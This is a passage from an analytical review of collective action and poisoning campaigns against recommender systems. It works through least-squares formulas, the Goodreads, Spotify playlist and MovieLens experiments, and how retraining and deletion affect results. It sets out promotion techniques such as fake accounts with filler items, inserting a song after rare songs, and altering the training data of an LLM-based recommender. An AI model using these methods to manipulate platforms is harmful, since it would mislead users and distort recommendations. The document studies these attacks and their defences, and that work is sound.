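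Average predicted relevance would rank these two campaigns in the wrong order. Before either one, the niche item scores 0 for all 388 users outside the group. The successful campaign, with one fan of each item, raises the average to 0.010, all of it from the four genuine fans, whose scores rise to 1. The campaign by sixteen fans of one item raises the average to 0.014, but most of that gain comes from the popular item's nine other fans. Their predicted score for the niche item rises to 0.46, and they still prefer the popular item. For the four genuine fans, the niche item scores 0.31 and the popular one 0.46, so the system recommends the popular one.

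The successful campaign also works with penalised matrix factorisation. With a penalty of λ = 3, the niche item's component shrinks from 3.66 to 0.66 but survives. The model predicts a score of only about 0.20 for the niche item among its fans, but it predicts 0.015 for each popular item, so the niche item still ranks first for them.

To use the formula, an organiser needs to know α and the shape of other people's tastes. Fedorova and colleagues provide a short algorithm that picks an η in the middle of the permitted range, about 0.85 in this example. Their Theorem 3.4 guarantees that this choice still works if the organiser's estimates are slightly wrong. Here the combined error in six quantities must stay below about 0.17. Two of the six are the number of popular items and the number of members, so miscounting either by one voids the guarantee. But the campaign can tolerate much more than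 the guarantee covers, and with η = 0.85 it would still work if eight of the sixteen members dropped out.

### What the guarantee assumes

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A group with eight fans of each of two popular items succeeds even though the formula doesn't guarantee it, and a group with one fan of each item needs η above only 0.58, while the formula gives a threshold of 0.70.

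The niche item can come first for its fans even if the recommender drops its component. Suppose the recommender always keeps exactly 16 components, as it might if the platform fixes the length of its vectors. After the campaign with η = 0.8, it drops the seventeenth component, at 3.66, but the niche item still scores 0.070 for its fans, against 0.064 for each popular item. The remaining components link the niche item weakly to all the popular items at once, so no single popular item gets much of the fans' score. With η = 0.7, the popular items would come first.

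A more serious problem is that the model starts from a complete table. The four fans' ratings are in it from the beginning, and the group only has to lift their pattern above the threshold. A real platform has seen only some of the ratings. Fedorova and colleagues first describe that situation through matrix completion, where the recommender looks for the table with the fewest components that matches every rating it has seen. Proposition 2.1 shows that if it has never seen a minority user like a niche item, the solution with the most zeros gives every niche item a score of 0 for everybody. In their example of 10 users and 10 items, two users each like one item that nobody else likes. Missing just those two ratings out of 100 is enough. (Other solutions can exist, and a recommender might find one of them instead.)

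Finding the table with the fewest components is computationally intractable in general, so the analysis uses a cut at α instead. This changes what a campaign can do. Under matrix completion, the group's ratings provide evidence about the niche item but not about its fans. If the recommender has seen no positive rating from those fans, it can fill their rows with zeros without adding a component. The solution with the most zeros therefore gives them a score of 0 for the niche item, however many people join the campaign. The campaign would help them only if it led the platform to show them the item and record their response. Theorem 3.2 therefore applies to fans whose recorded taste the platform treats as too weak to keep, but not to fans whose taste it has never observed.

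Real tastes also overlap, and an appendix to the paper drops the assumption that the majority and minority have nothing in common, but the conditions for its replacement guarantee are nearly impossible to meet. With ratings between 0 and 1, the square of the smallest singular value of the popular items' ratings must exceed about 5.66 × n^1.5 times the largest total rating of any unpopular item, where n is the number of items. For a catalogue of 10,000 items in which that total is only 4, every popular item needs at least 22.6 million raters. The promoted item must then meet the same standard against the remaining unpopular items, so the group would need millions of members too. Even then, the guarantee is only that users' total satisfaction rises, and some minority users may be worse off.

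These numbers are enormous because the proof uses a loose inequality that bounds every entry of a large matrix by the same worst case. Campaigns may still succeed when tastes overlap, but this theorem can't be used to predict the outcome on a platform of ordinary size.

The main results also assume that each user sees a single item. Fedorova and colleagues extend them to lists of length K, provided K is no more than the number of components in the majority block. η must then be lower than every majority user's K-th highest rating. In the 16-item example, majority users rate only one item above 0, so for a list of two that limit is 0 and no campaign qualifies. The campaign would still do no harm there, because the niche item would take the second place on the members' lists, which otherwise goes to another item they rate 0.

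### An experiment with book recommendations

Fedorova and colleagues then simulated a campaign on data from the book site Goodreads, inspired by TikTok users who deliberately engage with books by marginalised authors. Their recommender was a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They gave it a written list of up to 25 young-adult books that a user had recently shelved, read or rated before 2015, followed by four books from 2015. The model had to pick the two of those four that the user had shelved. They trained it on 85,238 users and tested it on 21,310 others.

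The campaign promoted ten books by ten little-known authors. Its members were a random 80 per cent of the training users who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books and none of the ten targets. In each member's data, a target book replaced the less popular of the two books the model was supposed to pick. Each member also gave four stars to earlier books by j of the target authors, with j set to 1, 3 or 7 in separate runs.

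The test of whether the targets reached the right readers used people who had actually shelved a target book, with two books by popular authors as the wrong options. The reported figures for the ten books add up to 149 such cases.

| Training data | Target recommended to readers who shelved it | Both picks right, all test users | At least one pick right, all test users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 47 of 149 (32%) | 66.9% | 98.8% |
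| Campaign, j = 1 | 145 of 149 (97%) | 64.8% | 98.6% |
| Campaign, j = 3 | 145 of 149 (97%) | 65.1% | 98.7% |
| Campaign, j = 7 | 142 of 149 (95%) | 64.0% | 98.6% |

Picking two of the four books at random would have found the target half the time, so the model without a campaign did worse than chance for these readers. When the wrong options came from only the 30 most popular authors, the model without a campaign found the target in 31 cases, and a campaign with j = 1 raised that to 143. Extra ratings for the authors' earlier books made no visible difference, which suggests that shelving the target itself caused most of the increase.

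The improvement is large, but the test can't show that the model learned who likes these books. During training, a target book was the right answer for many mainstream readers, so the model may have learned only to pick a target whenever one appeared. Since the test included only people who had shelved the target, always picking it would have given a perfect score. A better test would also offer the targets to people who don't want them.

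Fedorova and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal because the share of users with at least one correct recommendation fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points. But the share with both recommendations correct fell by 1.8 to 2.9 points. With j = 1, that drop is about 456 of the 21,310 test users, compared with 98 more correct recommendations of the targets. The two counts come from different tests, so they can't be subtracted, but they suggest that the gain left some users with worse recommendations, which doesn't happen in the theorem.

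The experiment also provides little evidence about the threshold in the theorem. It used a language model that reads book titles, which has no α and doesn't cut off components of a ratings table, and whose earlier training had already taught it something about books. The smallest group tested was 80 per cent of mainstream readers, far more than any real campaign could expect. The researchers thought smaller groups would probably work too, but retraining the model many times to check would have taken too much compute.

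### Whether the platform gains

These campaigns usually protest against a platform's algorithm, but Fedorova and colleagues argue that the platform may benefit. If the platform wants accurate recommendations, they measure its gain as the sum of users' true ratings for the items it shows them. In the 16-item example, the successful campaign raises this sum from 400 to 404 because four more people get something they like. If the platform wants engagement, they measure its gain as the sum of all the ratings users report, which rises from 404 to 416.8 because sixteen members each add 0.8.

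The accuracy argument requires the campaign to succeed, so it relies on the conditions of Theorem 3.2. The engagement argument holds almost by definition, since any campaign that adds interactions raises total engagement. Sixteen fans of one popular item would also raise the total to 416.8 without helping anybody. The measure also assumes that time spent on the niche item doesn't replace time spent on other items, and that advertisers value a protest click as much as a sincere one.

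A platform that cares about accuracy could also fix the problem itself, without waiting for a group of mainstream users to promote the niche item. Fedorova and colleagues cite David Liu, Jackie Baek and Tina Eliassi-Rad, who found that principal component analysis, a closely related method, also erases unpopular items as a platform grows. Their remedy is to give items different weights when computing the components, which can protect a niche item.

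## From a higher score to a place in the recommendation list

A platform typically ranks the items a user hasn't tried by predicted relevance and shows only the first K. A campaign therefore reaches an outsider only if it raises the target's score above that of the item that would otherwise take the last place. Let t be that K-th item's score for a user with vector u. The user's gap is t − u·v, and the target enters the list if its gain, u·(v̂ − v), exceeds the gap.

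The average predicted relevance does not measure these gaps, so it can rise without producing any new recommendations or fall while the target appears on many new lists.

### One campaign, two audiences

In the running example, three group members at (0.6, 0.8) move the item from (−0.8, 0) to about (−0.52, 1.90). Suppose the K-th item scores 1.5 for every outsider. The same campaign then has these effects on two different sets of ten outsiders.

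| Outsiders | Average score before | Average score after | Lists with the target before | Lists with the target after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at (0.5, 0.7) | −0.40 | 1.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Three at (0, 1), seven at (0, −1) | 0.00 | −0.76 | 0 | 3 |

In the first set, the target's score rises by 1.47 for everyone, which is too little to close the gap of 1.90 and put it on anyone's list. In the second, the score rises by 1.90 for three people, which is more than their gap of 1.50, so the target enters their lists. The score falls by 1.90 for the other seven, which lowers the average but doesn't change their lists, because the target wasn't on them.

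A lower score removes an item from a user's recommendations only if it was already there. An obscure item is on almost no lists, so a campaign can greatly lower its predicted score for most users while hardly reducing its exposure. For an item already on half of all lists, losing recommendations matters as much as gaining them.

The average also gives more weight to users with long vectors. Doubling the length of a user's vector doubles the target's gain, but it also doubles the gaps between items' scores, so the ranking stays the same. If the model includes item biases, the ranking can change, because the biases don't grow with the user's vector. A few users with long vectors can therefore account for most of the average gain but only a few of the target's recommendations.

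The least-squares formula also gives the number of members needed to reach a particular user. Let g be the user's gap and let c = (r − x·v) u·A⁻¹x. With m members the user's score rises by mc/(1 + ms), so the target enters the list when

m > g / (c − gs).

This requires c to be larger than gs, because the gain never exceeds c/s, however many members there are. For a user at (0, 1) in the running example, c is 1.98 and the limit is 2.79. Two members can close a gap of 1.5 and thirteen can close a gap of 2.5, but no number of members can close a gap of 2.8.

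The calculation assumes that the other items' scores do not change. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, wrote that a large rise in an item's predicted rating might not get it recommended, because the item may start too low or the attack may also change other items' scores. In matrix factorisation, filler interactions move the fillers' vectors and can raise the K-th item's score.

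### Four measures of success

Researchers have measured the success of a campaign in several ways, and these answer different questions.

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction shift | Mean of the score after minus the score before | How far did the scores move? |
| Relative change in rating | Change in rating, divided by the distance from the old rating to 5 | How much of the possible rise did the campaign achieve? |
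| Hit ratio | Share of users with the target in their top K | How many people could see the item? |
| Amplification | Change in hit ratio, divided by the share of the training data that the group edited | How much exposure did the group get for its effort? |

Prediction shift is the change in an item's average predicted relevance for users outside the group. Relative change in rating, a measure from Shams and Leith, treats a rise from 2 to 3.5 stars and a rise from 4 to 4.5 as equal, because each covers half the remaining distance to 5 stars.

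*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) has the attacker maximise hit ratio instead of the score. Shams and Leith avoided hit ratio because all users in one of their clusters get the same recommendation list, so a cluster's hit ratio can only be 0 or 1.

An appendix to their paper illustrates the difference. They counted a hit whenever the target's predicted rating reached four stars. The 100 fake accounts always produced a hit when there were 5, 50 or 100 genuine ratings from the targeted cluster, but never when there were 175 or 250, although the predicted rating still rose. Updating only the user vectors also raised the predicted rating without producing a hit.

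Hit ratio ignores where in the list the target appears. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey, pairs it with a measure that gives more credit for higher positions. The target's average rank among all items is another option, but it has the same weakness as the average score. In one test of *IndirectAD*, the method that promotes a target with the help of a second item, the target's average rank was about 20,340th out of 20,679 books because the system ranked it near the bottom for almost everyone. Yet it was in the top 20 for 0.36 per cent of the audience.

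### What small numbers of fake accounts achieved

*IndirectAD* also provides evidence on how often a small campaign produces no recommendations at all. It compares its indirect method with an existing one that promotes the target directly. The experiments used Amazon data on books and art supplies, game data from Steam, and MovieLens-1M film ratings. The recommenders were Hu and colleagues' weighted matrix factorisation and two neural networks. Fake accounts made up 0.1 or 0.05 per cent of users, which meant ten or five accounts in the book data.

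The next table gives the hit ratios for lists of 20 with matrix factorisation. The second column shows what the hit ratio would be if every user received 20 items at random.

| Dataset | Random lists | Share of fake accounts | No campaign | Direct injection | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1.14% |
| | | 0.05% | 0 | 0 | 0.38% |
| Art supplies | 0.08% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
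| | | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Steam | 0.30% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| | | 0.05% | 0 | 0 | 0.83% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.59% | 0.1% | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |
| | | 0.05% | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

Across all three recommenders and the first three datasets, direct injection left the hit ratio at exactly zero in eight of the 18 comparisons and never raised it above 0.12 per cent.

This is unsurprising given the least-squares formula for clicks. With the settings that Rendle, Zhang and colleagues used for MovieLens 20M (vectors of 128 numbers and a weight of 0.1 on missing entries), a group on the book data would need at least 17 accounts with an average s to close half the gap between its own predicted score and 1. The experiment had at most ten, and raising outsiders' predicted scores for the item above those for their K-th item is normally harder still.

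Even the indirect method's successes were small in absolute terms. All the hit ratios for books in this comparison are multiples of 1 in 1,050, which suggests that the 1.14 per cent was twelve people out of 1,050. On MovieLens, most of the gains may be noise. The hit ratio without a campaign should be the same at both injection rates, but with one of the neural networks it was 6.41 per cent at one rate and 7.04 per cent at the other. Only one of the indirect method's six gains on MovieLens is larger than that difference.

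An item's popularity also affected the results. For books in the top 5 per cent by clicks, the hit ratio without a campaign was between 0.27 and 0.67 per cent. With one neural network, direct injection at the 0.1 per cent rate raised it from 0.54 to 0.61 per cent, while the indirect method added 0.39 percentage points. With matrix factorisation, direct injection at the same rate lowered it from 0.67 to 0.64 per cent. For books between the 75th and 95th percentiles, the hit ratio without a campaign was at most 0.03 per cent, and direct injection left it at or near zero. In the less popular half of the catalogue, direct injection at the 0.05 per cent rate failed to promote the target, while the indirect method had some success at every level of popularity.

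Longer lists lower the K-th item's score, which narrows the gap a target must close to enter the list. With a randomly chosen audience and the 0.1 per cent rate, the indirect method reached 0.17 to 0.19 per cent of users with lists of 10, 0.28 to 0.50 per cent with lists of 20, and 0.68 to 0.81 per cent with lists of 50. Direct injection reached at most 0.07 per cent even with lists of 50, so its targets were not narrowly missing the top 20. Without any campaign, the figure was as high as 0.09 per cent.

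However, the zeros for direct injection at both rates may depend on details of the set-up. A separate experiment on detecting the fake accounts also used the book data, matrix factorisation and a randomly chosen audience. In that experiment, direct injection reached 0.31 per cent of users at the higher rate and 0.15 per cent at the lower one. The indirect method reached 0.74 and 0.19 per cent. That is about 2.4 times as many users at the higher rate, but the difference at the lower rate was within the range of random variation.

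### When the order of the songs matters

The playlist recommender that Baumann and Mendler-Dünner studied is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences. It gives each song a vector that doesn't depend on the song's position in a playlist. An attention function then combines the vectors of a playlist's songs, in order, into a playlist vector, which the model compares with each candidate song.

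During training, the system repeatedly splits playlists into a beginning and a continuation, and adjusts the model so that songs from the continuation score highly for the beginning. A song therefore scores highly after a sequence of songs, its context, if it often follows similar contexts in the training data. Fans who insert a song into their playlists can choose which contexts it follows.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated this with a million Spotify playlists made between 2010 and 2017, averaging 66 songs each. They treated between 10 and 20,000 randomly chosen playlists as belonging to fans, who each inserted the same new song once. After training, the model received the first one to ten songs of each of 10,000 test playlists and recommended songs to follow. They repeated this five times with different playlists.

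In the strategy that worked best for small groups, each fan placed the new song directly after the rarest song in their playlist. The table compares this with placing the song at a random position. Each share of test playlists reached is the amplification multiplied by the group's share of the data.

| Playlists edited | Amplification, after a rare song | Test playlists reached | Amplification, random position | Test playlists reached |
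|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.02%) | 22.8 | 0.46% | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 16.4 | 1.6% | 3.4 | 0.34% |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | 10.7 | 2.1% | 4.3 | 0.86% |

Only the top K songs are recommended, which explains why random placement failed for the smallest group. Two hundred insertions at random positions mostly follow contexts that already have many popular continuations. The new song's score rises a little in each of these contexts, but not enough to move the song into the top K.

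A new song faces less competition when a fan inserts it after a rare song, and nearly half the songs in the dataset appear in only one playlist. If a song already has 1,000 recorded successors, one insertion makes the new song about 0.1 per cent of what follows it. With only one existing successor, the new song becomes half of what follows, which can be enough to put it at the top of the recommendations for that context.

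The rare songs cannot directly account for most of the recommendations, though. At an amplification of 25, a group with 250 playlists reaches about 60 of the 10,000 test playlists. Even if each fan's rare song appeared in five of every million playlists, all 250 songs together would turn up in only about a dozen test playlists. The rest must come from contexts that the model represents similarly, which the study didn't identify.

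Inserting the song at random positions began to work at about 1,000 playlists, but the results varied widely between runs. Mean amplification across the five runs was 3.4, with a standard deviation of 4.5, as one would expect if the song crossed the cut-off in some runs and just missed it in others. Inserting the song at a fixed position near the start of the playlist hardly worked. Even with 2,000 playlists, the highest amplification for any position tested was 0.07.

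Larger groups did better with a different strategy. Fans placed the song just before a popular song that many of their playlists shared, so that their insertions reinforced one another in similar contexts. With 2 per cent of the playlists, amplification was about 10, so the song reached about a fifth of the test playlists. Amplification was lower than for the smallest groups, but total exposure was far higher.

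### What the fortyfold figure compares

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's best-known result is that fans can get a song up to 40 times more recommendations than an average song that appears equally often in the training data without a campaign. Since the campaign's amplification was about 25, an ordinary song of that frequency must have an amplification of about 0.6, meaning it gets less than its proportional share of recommendations. The 40-fold figure therefore partly reflects how badly the recommender treats rare songs. At 2 per cent of playlists, where ordinary songs have an amplification of 1.8, the advantage is only a little over five times.

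The size of the group behind the figure is less clear. The paper's introduction gives an amplification of up to 25 for as few as 60 playlists, but the results section gives it for 0.025 per cent of the data, or about 250 playlists. With 60 playlists, an amplification of 25 would mean recommendations for about 15 of the 10,000 test playlists.

Fans also need to know which songs are rare. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested this by replacing the exact song counts with Spotify stream counts from 2024, although the playlists were at least seven years older. A group with 1 per cent of the playlists kept over 85 per cent of its amplification, and a group with 0.1 per cent kept about half. The effect also depended on training the model for long enough. For the group of 1,000 playlists, amplification was 0.02 after one pass through the data, 25.8 after twelve and 16.4 after the usual eighteen, though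 results varied widely between runs.

Each recommendation that the new song gains takes a place from another song. With a group of 1 per cent, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found no systematic loss for any type of song. The popular songs that fans used as markers went from an average of 361 recommendations to 364, which is well within the margin of error. For the rare songs they used as markers, and for the other 2.2 million songs, the average change was zero to two decimal places.

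That last average is weak evidence, because 1,000 lost recommendations would average only 0.0004 each across 2.2 million songs. A more informative breakdown into 50 popularity bands showed losses at all levels of popularity, but no other song was affected nearly as much as the target. The effect on listeners was also limited. Even when the group controlled more than 3 per cent of playlists, fewer than 15 per cent of the target's recommendations displaced a song that the listener had included in the playlist.

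### What later work has added

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, includes the playlist study among methods for making algorithms fairer, as a way to help emerging artists. But the playlist study notes that popular artists, who have more fans to recruit, could use the same strategies.

Later work on collective action also studies places on lists rather than scores, including Karan and colleagues' experiments with two groups at once and Fedorova and colleagues' guarantee for niche items. The bibliography of *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) lists papers from a 2025 workshop on collective action at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, including one on altruistic campaigns in recommenders.

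Security research has moved towards recommenders built on language models, which use item descriptions as well as interaction histories. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) treats an item's title and its neighbours in users' histories as two separate influences on its exposure. Changing the title can raise an item's score without any new interactions, so a formula based only on interactions cannot predict that increase.

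*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* considers an attacker who can see only the lists the platform shows to the attacker's own accounts. Fans are in much the same position. In least squares, a group with a positive residual always raises the item's score for that group, so members may find the target on their own lists when few or no outsiders do.

### How much of the matrix-factorisation account carries over

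The distinction between scores and list places applies to any recommender that ranks by score. In the playlist model, a campaign can also move a playlist's vector from p to p̂. This adds the term (p̂ − p)·v̂ to the change in score, much as refitting the user vectors does. To isolate this term, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner inserted the target song into the same playlists in two ways, either just before one of three popular songs or at a random position. The song vectors were identical in both versions because they don't depend on order. The target song often reached the top 50 for the contexts it followed when it was placed before the popular songs, but generally did not when it was placed at random. Two campaigns can therefore give a song the same vector and have very different results, which cannot happen in matrix factorisation if the user vectors are fixed.

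The sign condition based on ū·A⁻¹x doesn't apply to the transformer, because the condition ignores order and the transformer has no information matrix. However, rare contexts resemble the directions in which an item's existing raters leave its vector unconstrained. In both cases, a small group has a large effect where the data contain little other evidence. This follows from the formula for the shift in least squares, but for the transformer it is an interpretation of the experiments.

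## What changes when the recommender is retrained

When new interactions arrive, a platform can recompute a single item's vector, the whole model, or something in between. The least-squares formula for the shift assumes only the target's vector changes. Other kinds of retraining violate one or more of its assumptions.

| What the platform does | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| Solves for the target's vector alone | None |
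| Continues training for a few steps | The fit is complete |
| Alternates between users and items until the vectors settle | The vectors of the group, the existing raters and the outsiders stay fixed |
| Fits a new model from a random start | The same, and the old and new vectors share the same axes |

Stopping training early can reverse the result, because the first gradient step and the full fit may move the average in opposite directions. A platform that runs a few steps every night serves recommendations from the intermediate states, while a platform that always fits the model completely never does.

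### From one round to the next

While the item vectors stay fixed, new accounts don't change any genuine user's vector. But once the vectors of the target and any filler items have changed, the next round also changes the vectors of everyone who rated one of these items, including the group's own members.

The running example shows how large these later changes are. Suppose each of the four existing raters and three group members has also rated nine films at (1, 0) and nine at (0, 1), and that these other films do not move. Their vectors had settled before the campaign. The last column gives the target's score for an outsider at (1, −0.5) who has not rated it.

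| Stage | Existing raters | Group | Target | Outsider's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | (1, 0) | (0.60, 0.80) | (−0.80, 0.00) | −0.80 |
| Target refitted | (1, 0) | (0.60, 0.80) | (−0.52, 1.90) | −1.46 |
| Raters and group refitted | (1.00, −0.07) | (0.57, 0.91) | (−0.52, 1.90) | −1.46 |
| Target refitted again | (1.00, −0.07) | (0.57, 0.91) | (−0.49, 1.82) | −1.39 |
| Everything settled | (1.00, −0.07) | (0.57, 0.91) | (−0.49, 1.81) | −1.39 |

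The group's vector moves towards the target's new position, and the existing raters' vectors move slightly away from it. Both changes make the ratings easier to fit, so the target's vector moves back a little. The outsider's score ends up 0.59 lower than before the campaign, compared with 0.66 lower after the first solve.

The formula is therefore a good guide here, but it can fail when the alignment is close to zero. For outsiders at (1, −0.16), the first solve lowers the target's score by 0.02, while the settled fit raises it by 0.02.

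In a real system, the other films' vectors would move as well. When a rater's vector changes, the vectors of all the films that person rated change too, and then the vectors of everyone else who rated those films. In the 943-person MovieLens data, where the average person has rated 106 of 1,682 films, this chain soon reaches most users. The effect normally weakens at each step because each vector depends on many ratings.

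When the recommender is trained on clicks, the effect reaches everyone sooner. The training data records a zero for each user who didn't click the target, so that user's vector changes as soon as the target's does. The change is small because the zero has a low weight and the target is one of thousands of items.

### Shams and Leith's joint fit

Shams and Leith checked their results for fixed user vectors by running standard matrix factorisation, which updates both user and item vectors, on the 943-person MovieLens data. The campaign's effect still spread to the other clusters and shrank as the targeted cluster supplied more genuine ratings. The other datasets showed a similar trend.

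This is good evidence that the fixed-user analysis describes the general pattern. But the procedure starts from the vectors as they were before the campaign, so the test probably covers alternation from a warm start and not from a fresh random one. The test also can't show whether the sign condition correctly predicts a fall, because the campaign raised the target's rating in every cluster.

Shams and Leith also tried a model in which two neural networks produce the user and item vectors and an inner product combines them. When they retrained only the item vectors, the campaign's effect spread to all the clusters. Retraining only the user vectors had a negligible effect in comparison. They suggest that a platform could therefore update item vectors less often than user vectors, which would slow a campaign's spread and leave time to look for suspicious ratings.

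### A fresh start turns the axes

Applying the same rotation matrix Q to every user vector u and every item vector v changes no predictions, because (Qu)·(Qv) = u·v. The vectors' lengths don't change either, so the penalty stays the same. The training objective therefore has the same value for the original and rotated vectors, and a model fitted from a new random start may end up with either.

For example, a quarter turn moves the target from (−0.52, 1.90) to (−1.90, −0.52) and the outsider from (1, −0.5) to (0.5, 1). The score is still −1.46. But subtracting the target's old raw vector, (−0.80, 0), from its rotated vector gives a shift of (−1.10, −0.52), when the real shift is (0.28, 1.90).

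In *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025) compared each item's vectors from two versions of a transformer-based recommender at Netflix, trained on data two weeks apart. The raw vectors were nearly orthogonal on average, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.042. After alignment, the mean was 0.82.

The alignment uses the rotation (or reflection) that brings the new item vectors as close as possible to the old ones. Finding it is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If the columns of X are the new vectors and those of Y the old ones, the solution is Q = UVᵀ, where YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition. Zielnicki and Hsiao first put each version's vectors into a standard form, which also leaves every score unchanged. A single target among thousands of items has little effect on the best rotation, so most of its own movement remains visible.

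Still, an average cosine similarity of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees. Vectors at Netflix moved that far in two weeks without any known campaign, partly because the data had changed. An aligned shift is evidence of a campaign only if it is large compared with the shifts of similar items.

*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how far apart aligned vectors can be. Suppose the dot products between all pairs of vectors in one version of the model differ from those in the other by a root mean square of at most ε. After the best rotation, the mean squared distance between matching vectors is then at most √(2D) ε, where D is the number of dimensions. With D = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.045, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.21. Because the limit applies to the average, one promoted item can move much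 further than the rest.

Comparing scores avoids the rotation problem but not the randomness of the fit. The objective can have several good solutions, so two fits to identical data may give different scores. A fair test therefore requires fitting the model several times with the group's interactions and several times without them, ideally using the same random seeds for both sets.

Training from a random start can also recover a dimension that a warm start leaves out. In the earlier 16-item example, a campaign raised the niche item's singular value from 2 to 3.66, above the penalty of 3. If the old model had dropped that taste completely, every vector starts with a zero in that dimension, and alternating least squares keeps it at zero however many rounds it runs. If tiny values remain, each full round multiplies them by about (3.66/3)², or 1.49, so values a millionth of their final size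 would need about 35 rounds to grow back. A campaign for a niche item could therefore succeed after a fresh fit but appear to fail after a short warm-started one.

### How people respond

Once a campaign puts the target item on outsiders' recommendation lists, the outsiders' reactions to it enter the next round of training. The formula for a group member's effect on the item also applies to each new rater, with the rater's own vector in place of x and their own rating in place of r.

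In the running example, the campaign raises the target film's score for outsiders at (0, 1) from 0 to 1.90. Suppose five of them watch the film. If they love it and rate it +2, the score for such users rises slightly, to 1.97. If they are indifferent and rate it 0, the score falls to 0.65. A few honest star ratings can therefore undo most of a misleading campaign's effect. A platform that records only clicks could count all five as supporters, even any who regretted watching.

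Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulated this kind of loop in *CoSimRec*. Coordinated accounts interact with a target item, the recommender updates, simulated ordinary users receive new lists and respond, and the recommender updates again. Each run has a matched run with the same users, items and random seed but no campaign. The main measure is the target's share of ordinary users' recommendation slots, minus its share in the matched run.

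Li and colleagues ran their most detailed test on LightGCN, a recommender that passes vectors along the links between users and items, so that each user's vector absorbs information from the items that user chose and from other users who chose the same items. They used MovieLens 1M data and nine target films, three each from the least popular, middling and most popular groups, and ran every condition with five random seeds. Fake profiles either contained only the target or linked it to 20 popular films.

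| Fake profiles | Extra share of slots, linked to popular films | Extra share, target only |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | essentially 0 | near 0 |
| 20% | 0.0004 to 0.0021 | near 0 |
| 25% | 0.034 to 0.036 | near 0 |
| 30% | 0.032 to 0.033 | near 0 |

The ranges cover the averages for the three popularity groups. At 25 per cent, all 45 combinations of film and seed showed a gain. A film can fill only one place on each list, so if the lists had ten places, as in the paper's main experiments, a share of 0.035 would mean that the film appeared on about 35 per cent of them.

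The near-zero results for target-only profiles fit the earlier analysis, in which accounts without fillers mostly lengthen the item's existing vector and add no paths to new audiences. The sudden rise between 20 and 25 per cent also makes sense, because the measure counts places on lists and a film's score can rise a long way before the film enters anyone's list.

A separate LightGCN test in the same paper, without the loop, shows this directly. On a smaller MovieLens dataset, adding 5 per cent fake profiles moved an obscure film up by about 1,250 places but not into any user's top 20. With 10 per cent, the film was in the top 20 for 5 per cent of users. With 20 per cent, it was there for 97 per cent of users, although it had risen only 165 places more than with 5 per cent fake profiles.

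Even within this paper, 20 per cent gave almost complete coverage in one experiment and had almost no effect in another. The 25 per cent figure comes from five seeds, one choice of fillers, one sample of films and one retraining schedule, and Li and colleagues warn against treating it as a universal threshold. *IndirectAD* used a different strategy and increased exposure with as few as 0.05 per cent of accounts.

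The simulated people are a further limitation, because they click on news, films and music according to the same hand-written rules. To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues replaced the rules with a model fitted to real clicks on news. With a simpler recommender that combines popularity, personal match and other signals, the target's extra share rose from 0.085 to 0.102. The difference is moderate, but the fitted model was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing clicked articles from ignored ones.

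### How long the effect lasts

A full least-squares fit does not depend on the order in which ratings arrived. The campaign's remaining effect at any later date is therefore the difference between a fit with the group's ratings and one without them. The original formula gives that difference if v and A include all the genuine ratings received by then.

Shams and Leith's experiments are therefore also evidence about how long the effect lasts, although they added the genuine ratings before the fake ones. By the fraction 100/(N + 100) given earlier, 100 fake accounts would still have about a tenth of their maximum effect after 900 genuine ratings from people with the group's tastes.

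Gradient descent forgets in a different way, because recent ratings can overwrite older ones. Let w be the difference between the item's vector and what it would have been without the campaign. When a genuine user with vector u rates the item, one gradient step changes this difference to

w − η[(u·w) u + λw].

Apart from the penalty's effect, each rating shrinks only the part of w that lies along that user's vector. Suppose the campaign left w = (0.28, 1.90), and twenty more people with the vector (1, 0) rate the film. With η = 0.1 and no penalty, the first number falls to 0.03 while the second stays at 1.90. As in the full fit, undoing a campaign requires ratings from people whose vectors overlap with the direction in which it moved the item.

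How long a campaign's effect lasts also depends on the training window. Maystre and colleagues imitated a platform that retrains every month on the previous six months of ratings. On that schedule, a campaign's interactions drop out of the data after six months. A model trained from scratch would then keep no direct trace of them, though any genuine clicks they prompted could remain in the data longer. A warm start begins from vectors the campaign already moved, so some of the campaign's effect could outlast its data, particularly in directions where few later ratings pull the item back.

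These are predictions from the training rules, not measurements. A direct test would inject one campaign, keep adding real interactions in the order they occurred, and track the target's exposure through several retrainings.

### Removing known accounts

If a platform knows which accounts took part, it can delete their interactions and refit. For a single least-squares solve, it only has to subtract m xxᵀ from the item's matrix and m r x from the right-hand side. If the user vectors are fixed, refitting recovers the original item vector exactly.

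Once the user vectors have also moved, deleting the group and solving again for the target leaves a small part of the shift in place. In the settled version of the running example, this gives (−0.80, 0.06) instead of (−0.80, 0), because the existing raters still have the vectors they acquired during the campaign. Further rounds of refitting would remove the rest.

On large platforms, deletions usually take effect only when the recommender is next retrained. For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. The leaders said that retraining happens weekly or monthly and can itself take up to a day. Machine unlearning aims to be faster by adjusting the trained model so that it resembles one trained without the deleted data.

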